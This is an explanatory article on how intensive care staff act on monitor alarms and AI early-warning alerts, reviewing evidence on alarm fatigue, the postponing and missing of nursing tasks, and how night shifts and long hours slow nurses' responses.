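# Acting on clinical alerts in intensive care: how night work, shift timing, handover and postponed tasks affect the response

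## How does an alert in intensive care become something a person does?

A clinical alert is a signal to hospital staff that a patient may need attention. Heart monitors, ventilators and drug pumps have sounded alarms for decades, and many hospitals now add messages from artificial intelligence (AI) software that estimates which patients are about to get worse. A staff member has to notice the alert, decide whether it matters and do the work, and at six in the morning that person may be eleven hours into a shift with another patient to look after. Failures in this response can be fatal. Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, cite 98 incidents in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff reacted wrongly or late to an alarm, 80 of which ended in a death.

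### Who works in an intensive care unit, and when

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats hospital patients whose heart, lungs, kidneys or other organs are failing or may fail at short notice. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* gives the World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine's definition, which includes specialised medical and nursing care, closer monitoring, and several ways of supporting organs until they recover.

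Much of the difference between an ICU and an ordinary ward is in nurse staffing. In Japan, according to *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, an ICU has one nurse for every two patients. A high-dependency unit, the level in between, has one for every four or five, and a general ward has one for every seven or ten. Ward nurses usually measure vital signs every few hours, whereas an ICU monitor reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level continuously. A ward patient can therefore decline unnoticed between measurements. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, often led from the ICU, that ward staff can call when they notice a decline.

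An alert usually reaches the bedside nurse first. Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026), in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, watched staff respond to 49 alarms in three ICUs in São Paulo. Nurses and nursing technicians answered 38, doctors eight and physiotherapists three. In North America, respiratory therapists look after the ventilators; elsewhere, physiotherapists, nurses or doctors share that job.

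Overnight, the doctor on the unit is often a resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty. The senior doctor, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care), may be at home. The minimum experience recommended for doctors on site can be low. In Germany, *Recommendations on the structure, personal, and organization of intensive care units* (Waydhas, Riessen and colleagues, 2023) calls for a doctor with at least three months of structured intensive care training to be on the unit around the clock, and for a second with six months' training to be in the hospital and ready to come. An intensivist should do a round at least once a day. Larger units should have an intensivist physically present during core hours on working days, but at other times the intensivist need only be immediately available.

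Rounds and handovers break up the day. A handover is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to the next. *The handovers of the doctors working at the intensive care unit*, which draws on interviews with six doctors and six nurses in 2019, describes the schedule in a Dutch ICU. The doctors' morning handover ran from 07:45 to 08:30, followed by a quick bedside round at 08:45, a longer round on every patient's treatment plan at 11:30, a team meeting about the most complex patients at 14:00, and the evening handover from 16:30 to 17:15. Together, these rounds and meetings were scheduled to take three and three-quarter hours.

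The nurses there worked different hours from the doctors. Their evening shift started at about 15:00, so an evening nurse with a worrying alert at 16:45 would have been looking for a doctor during the doctors' handover. Some other hospitals run two 12-hour shifts, where a nurse and a doctor may well tire and leave at the same time.

### Alarms, alerts and how many there are

A device alarm sounds at the bedside when a measured value crosses a limit, for example when oxygen saturation drops below 90%, or when the equipment has a fault such as a loose electrode. The patient hears it, as does everyone else nearby. Staff can change the limits to suit the patient, and 31 of 33 nurses in São Paulo regarded that as their job.

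Rule-based alerts come from software that applies a formula simple enough to work out on paper. The best-known formula is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), common on British wards, which gives points for each abnormal vital sign and adds them up. A total of five or more means the patient should have an urgent review. The alert typically goes to the ward nurse who entered the measurements, who decides whom to call. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* points out that such scores reflect the patient's risk at the moment of measurement and don't show whether it is rising or falling.

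An AI early-warning system is meant to fill that gap. Its model, trained on the records of earlier patients, uses continuous vital signs, laboratory results and their changes over time to estimate the risk of deterioration, or of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system sends an alert to a screen, a phone or sometimes a remote team. The time between the alert and the event it predicts is the lead time.

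The number of device alarms depends largely on the patient and the alarm limits. With an AI system, the hospital more or less controls the number of alerts through the threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more patients who will deteriorate but also flags more who won't. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) sets the threshold to fit the workload that alerts create. It cautions that benefit in practice also depends on how the alert arrives, when staff can silence it, whom they call next and what treatment follows.

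*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports about 122 patient-monitor alarms per bed per day in two ordinary ICUs in Berlin, and 151 in two temporary COVID-19 units, over 113 days in the winter of 2020–21. A nurse with two patients in the ordinary units would get an alarm about every six minutes, day and night. Of the 122 alarms, roughly 11 were red (events that may threaten life), about 108 were yellow (a value outside its limits) and five were technical. The logs left out ventilators, dialysis machines and drug pumps, so staff heard more alarms than this.

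Leiden's count is more than twice as high. Van Kekem (2025), in *Towards a Quieter ICU*, counted 635,717 audible alarms over 2,261 patient-days, or about 281 per patient per day. Units differ in their patients, their alarm limits and the devices they log, so a hospital planning for alerts would do better to count its own alarms.

Most of these alarms lead to no treatment. Citing earlier studies, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, put the actionable share of ICU alarms below 23%. Under the international standard, an alarm is actionable if someone ought to intervene within a time that depends on its priority. But to label a database of 13 million alarms, Klopfenstein and colleagues need a criterion a computer can check, so they use whether staff did intervene, for instance by changing a drug dose or increasing breathing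 support. This method counts a genuine warning that everyone ignored as an alarm that needed no action. Van Kekem, who put 88.7% of Leiden's oxygen-saturation alarms in the no-action group, also relied partly on what staff did next. The true share of needless alarms is surely large, but these methods will tend to overstate it.

Alerts also reach people who are already busy with something else. ICU clinicians switch tasks about 1.3 times a minute, compared with 0.9 in an outpatient clinic, according to *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records*. In *Effect of clinician attention switching on workload and wrong-patient errors*, Lou, Kim and colleagues (2022) used computer logs from four surgical ICUs in St. Louis to examine whether switching between patients' charts was associated with errors. They counted a likely error whenever a clinician cancelled an order and soon re-entered it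 for another patient. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, these errors were 28% more frequent when the rate of switching was high than when it was low. They were rare in either case, with 116 in about 340,000 ordering sessions. The researchers adjusted for the number of patients and orders, but a chaotic shift could still cause both the switching and the errors.

### From signal to finished task

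For an alert to help a patient, it has to fire, and then a member of staff has to notice it, judge what it means, decide whether to accept or dismiss it, take on the task that follows and finish it. Each step can fail in a different way.

Sometimes the alert never fires. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose alarms staff turned off after surgery and did not turn back on. Nobody recognised the patient's breathing trouble, and the patient died. Similarly, an AI system gives no alert when a deteriorating patient's risk estimate stays just under the threshold.

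Staff can also hear an alarm without knowing where it comes from. Berlin's temporary COVID-19 units had long corridors, closed doors and central screens only in the nurses' room. Staff began leaving doors ajar or putting loudspeakers in the hallway. Once they found the right room, they still needed about 30 seconds to put on protective clothing before going in.

Frequent needless alarms make it harder for staff to judge whether an alarm matters. A nurse who has silenced forty harmless alarms since midnight has reason to expect that the next one is harmless too. Alert fatigue, which nursing studies usually call alarm fatigue, is the loss of attention that follows many alerts that needed no action. In São Paulo, 69 of 92 nurses and technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. The figure reflects the impressions of people who respond to alarms themselves, but it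 does not measure whether they reacted more slowly.

Next, the clinician accepts or dismisses the alert. Software often records a dismissal, sometimes with a reason. For a bedside monitor alarm, the equivalent is pressing a button to silence it, which Lewandowska and colleagues describe staff doing at the central station without looking at the patient. Monitor logs seldom show why an alarm stopped. Wunderlich and colleagues could measure how long each Berlin alarm lasted but not how quickly staff responded, because the logs did not show whether the patient had recovered, a nurse had treated the problem, or a nurse had just silenced the alarm.

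Once staff accept that a patient needs something, someone still has to do it. One ventilator alarm in São Paulo, for abnormal airway pressure, went on for 14 minutes before a nurse attended, and the nurse then contacted a physiotherapist. The researchers do not say what the physiotherapist did or how soon. Passing on a task like this is often sensible, and the physiotherapist may well have been the right person here. Passing on a task when no formal rule covers it is called offloading, and the task can be left undone if each person thinks the other is doing it.

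Once staff start the work, another alarm may interrupt it. Of the 92 staff in São Paulo, 66 said that answering an alarm pulled them away from another patient's care. A prompt response to one patient can therefore leave another patient's care unfinished, and some of that becomes missed care, meaning needed care that staff leave out or delay significantly.

The word "response" can refer to almost any of these steps. Diekmann and colleagues report a mean response time of 2.5 minutes in São Paulo, measured until a member of staff attended to the alarm. Van Kekem reports a median of 8.2 minutes for actionable oxygen alarms, measured until a change in treatment, most often an increase in oxygen. Because the two measurements end at different steps, they don't show that the nurses in São Paulo were faster.

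AI alerts pass through the same steps, but they are harder to judge. A nurse can check a low oxygen reading in seconds by seeing whether the sensor is on the finger and whether the patient's lips are blue. An alert that a patient has a high risk of sepsis in the next six hours may concern someone who looks well, and the nurse cannot tell at a glance whether it is right.

### Three clocks that run together

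If a hospital finds that staff act on fewer alerts at 06:00 than at 20:00, sleepiness is only one possible explanation. For a nurse on a 12-hour night shift from 19:00 to 07:00, 06:00 is close to the time when the body clock brings alertness to its lowest. The nurse has also worked for eleven hours by then, and the day shift arrives in an hour.

The time of day, the hours since the shift began and the time left until it ends could each affect the response for a different reason. A sleepy nurse might miss an alert. After eleven hours of work, a nurse might be worn out whatever the time of day. A wide-awake nurse with an hour to go might reasonably leave a two-hour job for the next shift. The remedies also differ, since a nap or brighter light does not help when a job is too long for the time remaining.

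When everyone works the same roster, 06:00 always falls eleven hours into the shift, with one hour left. A chart of responses by hour therefore cannot separate the effects of time of day, hours worked and hours left, however many nights of data it includes. Separating them requires data from people on different shifts. Each comparison in the table changes one of these three variables and holds the other two constant.

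| Shift | Moment | Hours worked | Hours left | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00–07:00 | 06:00 | 11 | 1 | – |
| 07:00–19:00 | 18:00 | 11 | 1 | Time of day |
| 23:00–07:00 | 06:00 | 7 | 1 | Hours worked |
| 19:00–09:00 | 06:00 | 11 | 3 | Time left |

Even these comparisons are hard to interpret, because the work changes between shifts as well as the worker. Leiden's alarms peaked in the morning and afternoon shifts. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* reports that registered nurses on three general medical wards spent 70% of their time on indirect care, meaning work away from the patient, by day and 58% at night. There are also fewer doctors around at 06:00, and the intensivist may be asleep. A slow response at dawn might happen because the nurse is tired or because the nurse cannot find anyone to ask.

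### What "urgent" means

How much timing can affect the response to an alert depends on whether the task can wait. Clinicians call a task urgent when harm will follow soon if nobody does it. Urgency is easy to confuse with how ill the patient is. Someone on a ventilator and a dialysis machine may be desperately ill and need nothing urgent for the next three hours, while a fairly healthy patient with a blocked airway needs help within minutes. Many hospitals rank "emergency" above "urgent". For example, a patient with a NEWS total of five needs an urgent review, and one with a total of seven needs an emergency review.

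Staff do seem to sort alarms by urgency. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed the most urgent monitor alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the next level down in 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to the top level by one second, but only about five to slow the response to the next level by the same amount. These were emergency departments, not ICUs, and confirming an alarm is far from treating the patient, but it makes sense that staff with too much to do would delay the less urgent work.

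Non-urgent tasks, such as turning a patient in bed, cleaning the mouth, taking a routine blood sample and updating the notes, still have to be done. A patient who is turned an hour late will probably come to no harm, but one who is not turned all night may develop pressure sores. Because each postponement is harmless by itself, the task rarely becomes urgent enough for anyone to insist on it.

An AI early-warning alert is hard to place on this scale. It warns of a serious, often life-threatening event, but the task it calls for (examining the patient, perhaps repeating a blood test) can nearly always wait a little when the lead time is several hours. A longer lead time increases the benefit of acting early, but it also makes it easier for a busy nurse at 06:00 to leave the task until 07:00.

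## Which tasks are done at once, and which are put off or missed?

A nurse who leaves an alert until 07:00 has ranked it below something else. Staff make such choices throughout a shift, mostly out of habit and without recording them. Nursing researchers call this implicit rationing. When clinicians can't give all the care needed, they decide informally what to give first and what to delay or withhold. Explicit rationing follows a published rule, such as the World Health Organization's priority list for scarce COVID-19 vaccines.

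### How staff rank their work

One detailed account of this ranking comes from residential aged care. For *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing in Australian Long‐Term Aged Care*, Wang, Bail and Traynor (2026) interviewed 26 nurses, managers and care workers, then took the results to focus groups with 18 more. The staff described much the same sequence on busy shifts.

Staff begin by mentally prioritising scheduled work, such as the medication round, alongside call bells and sudden changes in a resident's condition. They put anything dangerous or time-critical first. When several bells ring at once, most staff speak to each resident before choosing whom to help first, although one care worker answered bells in the order they rang.

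Next they try to delegate the less urgent tasks. If no colleague is free, they postpone those tasks and reprioritise as the shift changes. One nurse was on a medication round when a resident asked for a cushion. Every care worker was busy, so she promised to bring it after the round. Before she had finished, she met a care worker who had just become free and passed the request on.

A task can go through this loop several times. If urgent work keeps arriving, staff eventually give up on the lowest-priority tasks for that shift, which then pass to the next shift or never get done. When a home is very short of staff, a manager may decide at the start of the shift what won't be done that day. Delegated tasks can also be missed. One participant described finding at the end of a shift that nobody had done a job the participant thought a colleague had taken on.

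Staff decide which tasks to do first mainly by asking what will happen if they put a task off. They consider the consequences for the resident and for themselves. One manager mentioned annoyed colleagues, a shouting boss and the risk of losing the job. Residents who complain, or whose families complain, tend to get attention sooner. Where an organisation concentrates on reportable measures such as falls and weight loss, staff sometimes favour the tasks that affect those numbers. For the same reason, a hospital that started tracking how fast staff answer alerts might get faster answers at the expense of work it doesn't track.

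Staff also save time by doing a task less thoroughly. A care worker would give a resident a wash instead when a shower needed two people. A nurse admitted rushing a meal to answer a call bell, knowing the resident had not eaten properly. With an alert, the equivalent would be glancing at the patient from the doorway instead of examining them, and a response log might record both the same way.

These findings come from staff describing their own shifts, not from observation. In aged care, unlike intensive care, staff often know residents well and many tasks can safely wait a day. Still, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which ICU nurses in China described a very similar sequence of setting priorities, seeking help, delaying care and omitting it.

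### What ICU nurses treat as work that cannot wait

*Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models* (López Cárdenas, Gil Vidal and colleagues, 2023) describes what is on the list in intensive care. The researchers held 14 interviews and a focus group in 2020 and 2021, covering two units of one hospital in Medellín, Colombia. In one unit, each nurse had three patients. In the other, a single nurse was responsible for 13, and nursing assistants with two patients each gave most of the bedside care.

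Despite that difference, staff in both units gave priority to unstable patients, blood cultures (samples that show whether bacteria are in the bloodstream) and drugs. A patient with low blood pressure needed treatment immediately. Staff gave lower priority to what they called secondary care, which included emotional support, contact with families, comfort, records and surveillance (the regular checks that catch a new problem early). They delayed these tasks, did them less often or left them out. Assistants mentioned patients who should have been turned every two hours and weren't, and catheter bags that no one had time to empty every hour.

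Stable patients lost time when another patient deteriorated, because the nurse might spend the whole day in that cubicle. In one assistant's words, "the other patients lose out". The same happened when someone had to accompany a patient to a scan. Both units also assigned patients by bed position, without measuring how ill they were, so one person could end up with several of the hardest cases. Patients who were awake and recovering could wait a long time for help with eating. One nurse described a patient who needed 15 minutes of breathing exercises to come off oxygen, and who stayed on it if the nurse couldn't find the time.

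This order of priorities fits poorly with early-warning alerts. An alert about a patient who looks stable calls for extra surveillance, which these nurses put in the second tier, and that patient already gets less of their time because a sicker patient nearby needs it. López Cárdenas and colleagues did not study alerts, and because of the pandemic they interviewed staff by video and could not observe the units. But the staff had no obvious reason to invent a ranking that embarrassed them, and several said they felt guilty about it.

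### How common missed care is

Researchers have measured unfinished care under several names, and Chiappinotto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2022) trace the main ones in *Antecedents of unfinished nursing care*. "Tasks left undone", from 2004, covers activities that nurses didn't finish on their last shift because they lacked time. "Missed nursing care" is broader and also counts long delays. The Swiss nurse researcher Maria Schubert and colleagues defined "implicit rationing" as withholding necessary care or failing to carry it out. Wang and colleagues use that term for the whole process of deciding the order of the work, with missed care as one possible result. Each term has its own questionnaire, so a late drug dose may count in one survey and not in another.

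*Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings* (Sarpong, Gent and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys of this kind from hospitals around the world. The review covers 45 studies and 139,454 nurses, with literature searches up to December 2022, and excludes children's and maternity units.

| Task | Nurses reporting it missed (pooled estimate) |
|---|---|
| Helping patients walk | 45.8% |
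| Mouth care | 35.9% |
| Emotional support | 33.2% |
| Bathing | 30.8% |
| Feeding | 30.0% |
| Medication | 28.5% |
| Documentation | 26.9% |
| Hand washing | 18.2% |
| Discharge planning | 17.8% |
| Vital signs | 10.5% |

The order fits what the Colombian nurses described, with physical and emotional care at the top and measurements at the bottom. Medication seems not to fit, since the same nurses said drugs couldn't wait. This may be partly because many of these surveys count a late dose as missed.

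The percentages are shares of nurses, not of tasks, so the first row does not mean that 46% of planned walks never took place. The studies also disagree widely. The statistic I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 99% for every task. The averages combine such different hospitals and questionnaires that they are a poor guide to any one unit, and the ranking of tasks is more useful than the percentages.

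### Do nights really show more missed care?

Surveys don't consistently show more missed care at night, even though fewer people are on duty and staff are fighting sleep.

*Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* (Pragosa, Roque and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of emergency nurses from 2018 and 2022. Only nurses who said their workplace resembled an inpatient ward were asked about missed care, and 189 answered in 2018 and 209 in 2022. About 6% of these nurses had finished all the necessary care on their last shift. On average, they had left out 5.4 of 13 listed tasks in 2018 and 5.9 in 2022. Night nurses reported the fewest missed tasks in both years, while afternoon nurses reported the most in 2018 and morning nurses the most in 2022. The researchers did not test whether the differences between shifts could be due to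 chance, and the nurses were volunteers who answered an online questionnaire.

Alshammari, Alsaleh and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Missed Nursing Care and Nurse Fatigue*, surveyed 183 nurses in five Saudi hospitals and found no significant difference in missed care by shift type (p = 0.226). Only 11 of the nurses worked nights full time, though, so the survey could have missed a large difference. It also found no significant difference by number of patients per nurse, even though the nurses named short staffing as the main reason for missed care and many other studies have linked the two. If the survey missed an effect of patient load, its result is also weak evidence that night work makes no difference. Tiredness hardly correlated with missed care either. The only correlation reported as significant, with poor recovery between shifts, was weak (r = −0.12). The paper gives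 its p-value as 0.04, but the usual formula gives about 0.11 for a correlation of that size among 183 people.

Chiappinotto and colleagues, who reviewed 58 studies published up to January 2020, also found conflicting results for day and night shifts. The evidence on staffing was much more consistent, with nurses generally reporting more unfinished care when they each had more patients.

The claim that nurses miss more care at night has poor support, and the Portuguese survey found less missed care reported at night. However, these surveys don't show that nights are safer. Some of the 13 tasks in the Portuguese survey, such as preparing families for discharge and teaching patients about their condition, are rarely due at 03:00. If a day nurse misses four of 12 tasks due and a night nurse misses three of six, the night nurse reports fewer missed tasks but has missed half of the work, compared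 with a third by day. A fair comparison needs the number of tasks due on each shift, which these surveys don't collect.

Self-report has other blind spots:

- Nurses can't report what they never noticed, such as a slow decline between two checks.
- They may not count work that they regard as someone else's. In Australia, some registered nurses did not see personal care as missed once they had delegated it to a care worker, even if the care worker never got to it.
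- They may not count work that they passed to the next shift.
- The Portuguese survey asked about care left undone for lack of time, so it would not pick up a task that a nurse forgot or avoided.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems. Chiappinotto and colleagues include an English study that used routine ward data to find missed vital-sign checks without relying on nurses' memory. A comparison of night and day in intensive care would need similar data. Pragosa and colleagues studied emergency services, and only 12% of the nurses in the Saudi survey worked in an ICU.

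### When staff put off what they are unsure about

*Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024), a field study of ventilator care, suggests a cause of missed care other than the one most often given, too much work for too few people. It examined why ICU staff so often fail to follow Wake Up and Breathe, a protocol that helps them decide when a patient can come off a ventilator. Each extra day on the ventilator adds to the risk of pneumonia and lung damage, but taking the patient off too soon is also dangerous because staff may have to put the breathing tube back.

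The protocol runs once a day for patients who qualify. The nurse stops the sedative drugs and checks whether the patient can cope with being awake. A respiratory therapist then withdraws the ventilator's support and watches whether the patient breathes comfortably without it. If the patient struggles, the support goes back on. Otherwise, the nurse, therapist and doctor decide together whether to remove the breathing tube.

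If the nurse stops the sedative long before the therapist arrives, the patient lies awake and distressed with a tube down the throat. If too much sedative remains, the patient may fail the breathing test for that reason alone. Both tests should ideally be finished before the morning round, when the team decides whether to take the patient off the ventilator. If they are done later, the patient often stays on the ventilator until the next day. This delay matters because clinical trials have shown that the protocol shortens the time on a ventilator and reduces deaths.

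Yildirim and colleagues spent more than 40 hours observing staff in three medical ICUs, interviewed 17 of them and ran four design workshops. Staff were often unsure how the protocol applied to a particular patient. They didn't know whether the patient qualified, when the therapist would come, whether the doctor wanted the test done, or which drugs counted as sedatives. So they did other tasks that they were certain about, and the time for the test passed. The researchers call this procrastination and think it was largely unconscious. Disagreement with guidelines was not a substantial obstacle in these units, although earlier research had listed it among the main ones, along with lack of time, unfamiliarity and poor coordination.

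That last point is an interpretation, since nobody can observe an unconscious motive directly. The study also can't show how much of the delay came from uncertainty and how much from workload. The two surely make each other worse, because a busy nurse has less time to phone the therapist and ask, but they need different remedies. Workload should cause less delay on a quiet shift or with an extra nurse. Uncertainty can hold up a task even when the nurse has a free half-hour, and an extra nurse may be just as unsure. Nurses need answers to their questions, and most of the open questions here were about organisation. A unit could agree in advance on a time for the therapist's visit, a list of sedatives, and a rule that the test goes ahead unless the doctor objects.

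Surveys of missed care would probably overlook this kind of deferral, because a nurse who turns to clearer tasks during a busy morning will remember the morning as busy. Deferral is also likely to affect the response to AI alerts. A drug due at 06:00 comes with a name, a dose and a patient, whereas a high risk score may leave a nurse wondering what is wrong, what to check and whether the doctor would want a call. The nurse may then choose the clearer task even on a night with time for both.

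### Is postponing a failure?

Many staff would say that a postponed task has not been missed. A nurse manager told Wang and colleagues that it was unfair to expect one shift to finish everything in a care home that runs day and night. A care worker who was there five days a week did not regard a task done the next day as missed. The researchers largely accept this view. They call care delayed if it is given within an acceptable time for that task, and missed if it isn't. The acceptable delay may be only minutes for medication or help with the toilet, while other tasks can wait a day or more. They expect the limits to be tighter in hospitals.

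By that standard, much of the postponing in intensive care is sound triage. A nurse who delays one patient's mouth care to treat another's falling blood pressure has made the right choice, and a rule against any delay would make care worse. Postponing is harder to defend when staff have not weighed one need against another, as when they attend first to whoever complains loudest.

Delay caused by uncertainty can also look like caution. Removing a breathing tube too early is dangerous, so a nurse who is unsure about a patient on a ventilator might reasonably hesitate. But the breathing test is meant to settle that doubt, and the therapist can restore the support if the patient struggles. Putting off the test leaves the doubt unresolved. The same argument applies to a doubtful alert when the next step is only to examine the patient.

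The evidence that missed care harms patients is suggestive but weak. One unit in Medellín had gone a year without a case of pneumonia. When a case occurred, staff reviewed it and found that they had missed patients' mouth care at certain times. The link is plausible because mouth care reduces the risk of pneumonia in hospital. But patients on ventilators can get pneumonia despite good care, and a single case can't show what caused it.

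*What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* (Recio‐Saucedo, Dall'Ora and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 14 studies from hospital wards and nursing homes. Four linked missed care to lower patient satisfaction. Seven linked it to one or more other problems, including drug errors, urinary infections, falls, pressure ulcers and readmission to hospital. Three looked at deaths, but the review found no clear association. Sarpong and colleagues cite more recent work that links unfinished care with deaths, including a 2018 study of surgical patients in nine countries.

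Most of the studies in the 2017 review relied on nurses or patients to report the outcomes. Where the same nurses also reported the missed care, a discouraged nurse might overstate both. Short staffing could also cause harm in other ways, such as slower recognition of a crisis, in which case missed care would partly be a sign of an overstretched ward. Even so, missed care is linked to worse outcomes in several countries, and how it causes harm is well understood for tasks such as turning patients. A hospital can't use these studies to judge a particular postponement, because that depends on how long the task could safely wait and whether anyone came back to do it.

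## What do night work and long hours do to attention and decisions?

Sleepiness can interfere before a nurse has the chance to put off a task, because the nurse may not notice it at all. An alarm may sound without anyone taking it in, or someone may look at a falling blood pressure without registering it. There is good evidence that night work dulls attention. Researchers disagree much more about whether making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse, and many of the studies on that question come from daytime work outside intensive care.

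### The body clock and time awake

In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed that two processes together determine how sleepy a person is, and this two-process model is still the usual starting point. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, a cycle of about 24 hours that light keeps in step with the day. The clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the evening and least strongly at night, typically between about 03:00 and 06:00. On a normal day the two processes roughly cancel out. Sleep pressure is higher at 18:00 than at 10:00, but the clock also promotes wakefulness more strongly at 18:00, so most people feel about equally alert at both times.

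At night, the effects of sleep pressure and the body clock add up. A nurse who gets up at 08:00 and starts a first night shift at 19:00 has been awake for 22 hours by 06:00, when her body clock is near its lowest point. She can lower the sleep pressure by sleeping during the day before the second night, but her body clock makes it harder to stay asleep then, and she will probably wake too early. Working several nights in a row rarely shifts her body clock to a night schedule, partly because she travels home in daylight.

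Night work and long hours badly impair sustained attention. Researchers usually measure it with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a screen for up to ten minutes and presses a button whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. Staying awake for a long time causes lapses, in which the person takes half a second or more to respond, or doesn't respond at all. Between lapses the same person can be almost as quick as usual, so tired staff may believe they are coping. An extra hour awake causes more lapses at 05:00 than at 17:00. Watching a stable patient's monitor at 04:00 is a similar task, with long quiet stretches between the signals that matter.

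In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared the effects of tiredness and alcohol. After 17 hours awake, their volunteers did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. The volunteers had got up in the morning, so they reached 17 hours awake in the small hours, and the body clock contributed to the result.

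Intensive care doctors also do worse on cognitive tests after a night shift. Maltese and colleagues tested 24 senior doctors and 27 residents from three ICUs, once after a night of rest and once after a night shift (*Night shift decreases cognitive performance of ICU physicians*, 2016). All four abilities they measured, including working memory and processing speed, were worse after the shift, and seniors declined about as much as residents. Because people tend to do better on a test the second time, the researchers randomised which condition came first and changed the content between sessions, according to The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care research.

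Both sessions followed a night, so the decline is probably due more to lost sleep and hours of work than to the time of day. But the study can't separate the effects of lost sleep from those of work, and it doesn't show how often a doctor in that state overlooks an alarm or chooses the wrong drug.

### How long nurses take to answer as the shift goes on

The most detailed bedside evidence comes from *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), by the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues in Philadelphia. They filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on one medical ward, not an ICU, and captured 11,745 monitor alarms in 551 hours of video.

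For *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) used small cameras to film each child's room and the central monitoring station for about six hours. They matched the video to the monitor's log, then noted for each alarm whether it was genuine, whether it needed action, who came and how soon. Response time ran from the start of the alarm until staff entered the room or looked at the central screen. The team analysed response times only for alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room. A parent had to be there to give consent, so the study missed children whose parents were away.

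Nurses took 15% longer to respond to alarms with each hour of their shift, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Response time rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. The median, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes. Only 50 of the alarms, about one in 235, were actionable.

Other circumstances mattered as much or more. All the times below are adjusted medians, in minutes.

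| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has two or more | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Child has complex medical needs | 5.3 | General paediatric patient | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed action | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
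| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The last row probably reflects trust that a parent will call for help. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, ward nurses who chose not to go to an alarm most often mentioned that it had been brief or that there was something reassuring, such as a relative in the room.

Nurses responded quickly to the most important alarms. The average response to the 50 actionable alarms was under a minute, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, and the median response to lethal rhythms was 1.2 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues think that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. The possible harm must matter too, since all five alarms for critical rhythms in the team's earlier pilot study were false. A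 child in cardiac arrest may die within minutes if a nurse ignores the alarm, so even a small chance that it is real justifies a fast response. With so few of these alarms, it would be hard to tell whether the response to them also slowed late in the shift.

Tiredness may not account for all of the 15% an hour. By the eighth hour, a nurse has also had time to learn which patients' alarms are usually harmless, and unfinished work has built up. Hours worked, alarms heard and familiarity with the patient all rise together, so the study cannot show how much each contributes.

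Some of the results point to learning. Nurses came faster to a child whose earlier alarm had needed action, which tiredness would not explain. Nurses in their first year responded in half the time the others took, which would fit with distrust of alarms building over a career, although new nurses may simply be more cautious. But the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to the response.

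*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, the 2015 pilot by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, found that the more needless alarms a child had set off in the past two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The pilot filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in a paediatric ICU. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in the ICU and 9.8 on the ward, and the pattern held in both places. The pilot was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was, and a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may well keep the nurse busy. The later study did adjust for such things, so it is the better guide here, though it had no ICU patients. Distrust of alarms could also build over longer than two hours, such as a whole shift or years.

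*Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*, in The Hospitalist, reports that response times got worse after Harlem Hospital Center in New York cut the number of ICU alarms. Long-standing distrust of alarms would explain this. Afua Kunadu, who presented the results, thought staff might need years to relearn that an alarm calls for a response.

A survey of 400 Polish ICU nurses provides weak evidence that long shifts increase alarm fatigue. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) found slightly higher alarm-fatigue scores among nurses on 12-hour shifts than among those on 8-hour or 24-hour shifts in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*. If long hours were the cause, nurses on 24-hour shifts should have had the highest scores. The statistical model, which also included training and type of unit, explained at most 6% of the differences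 in scores between nurses.

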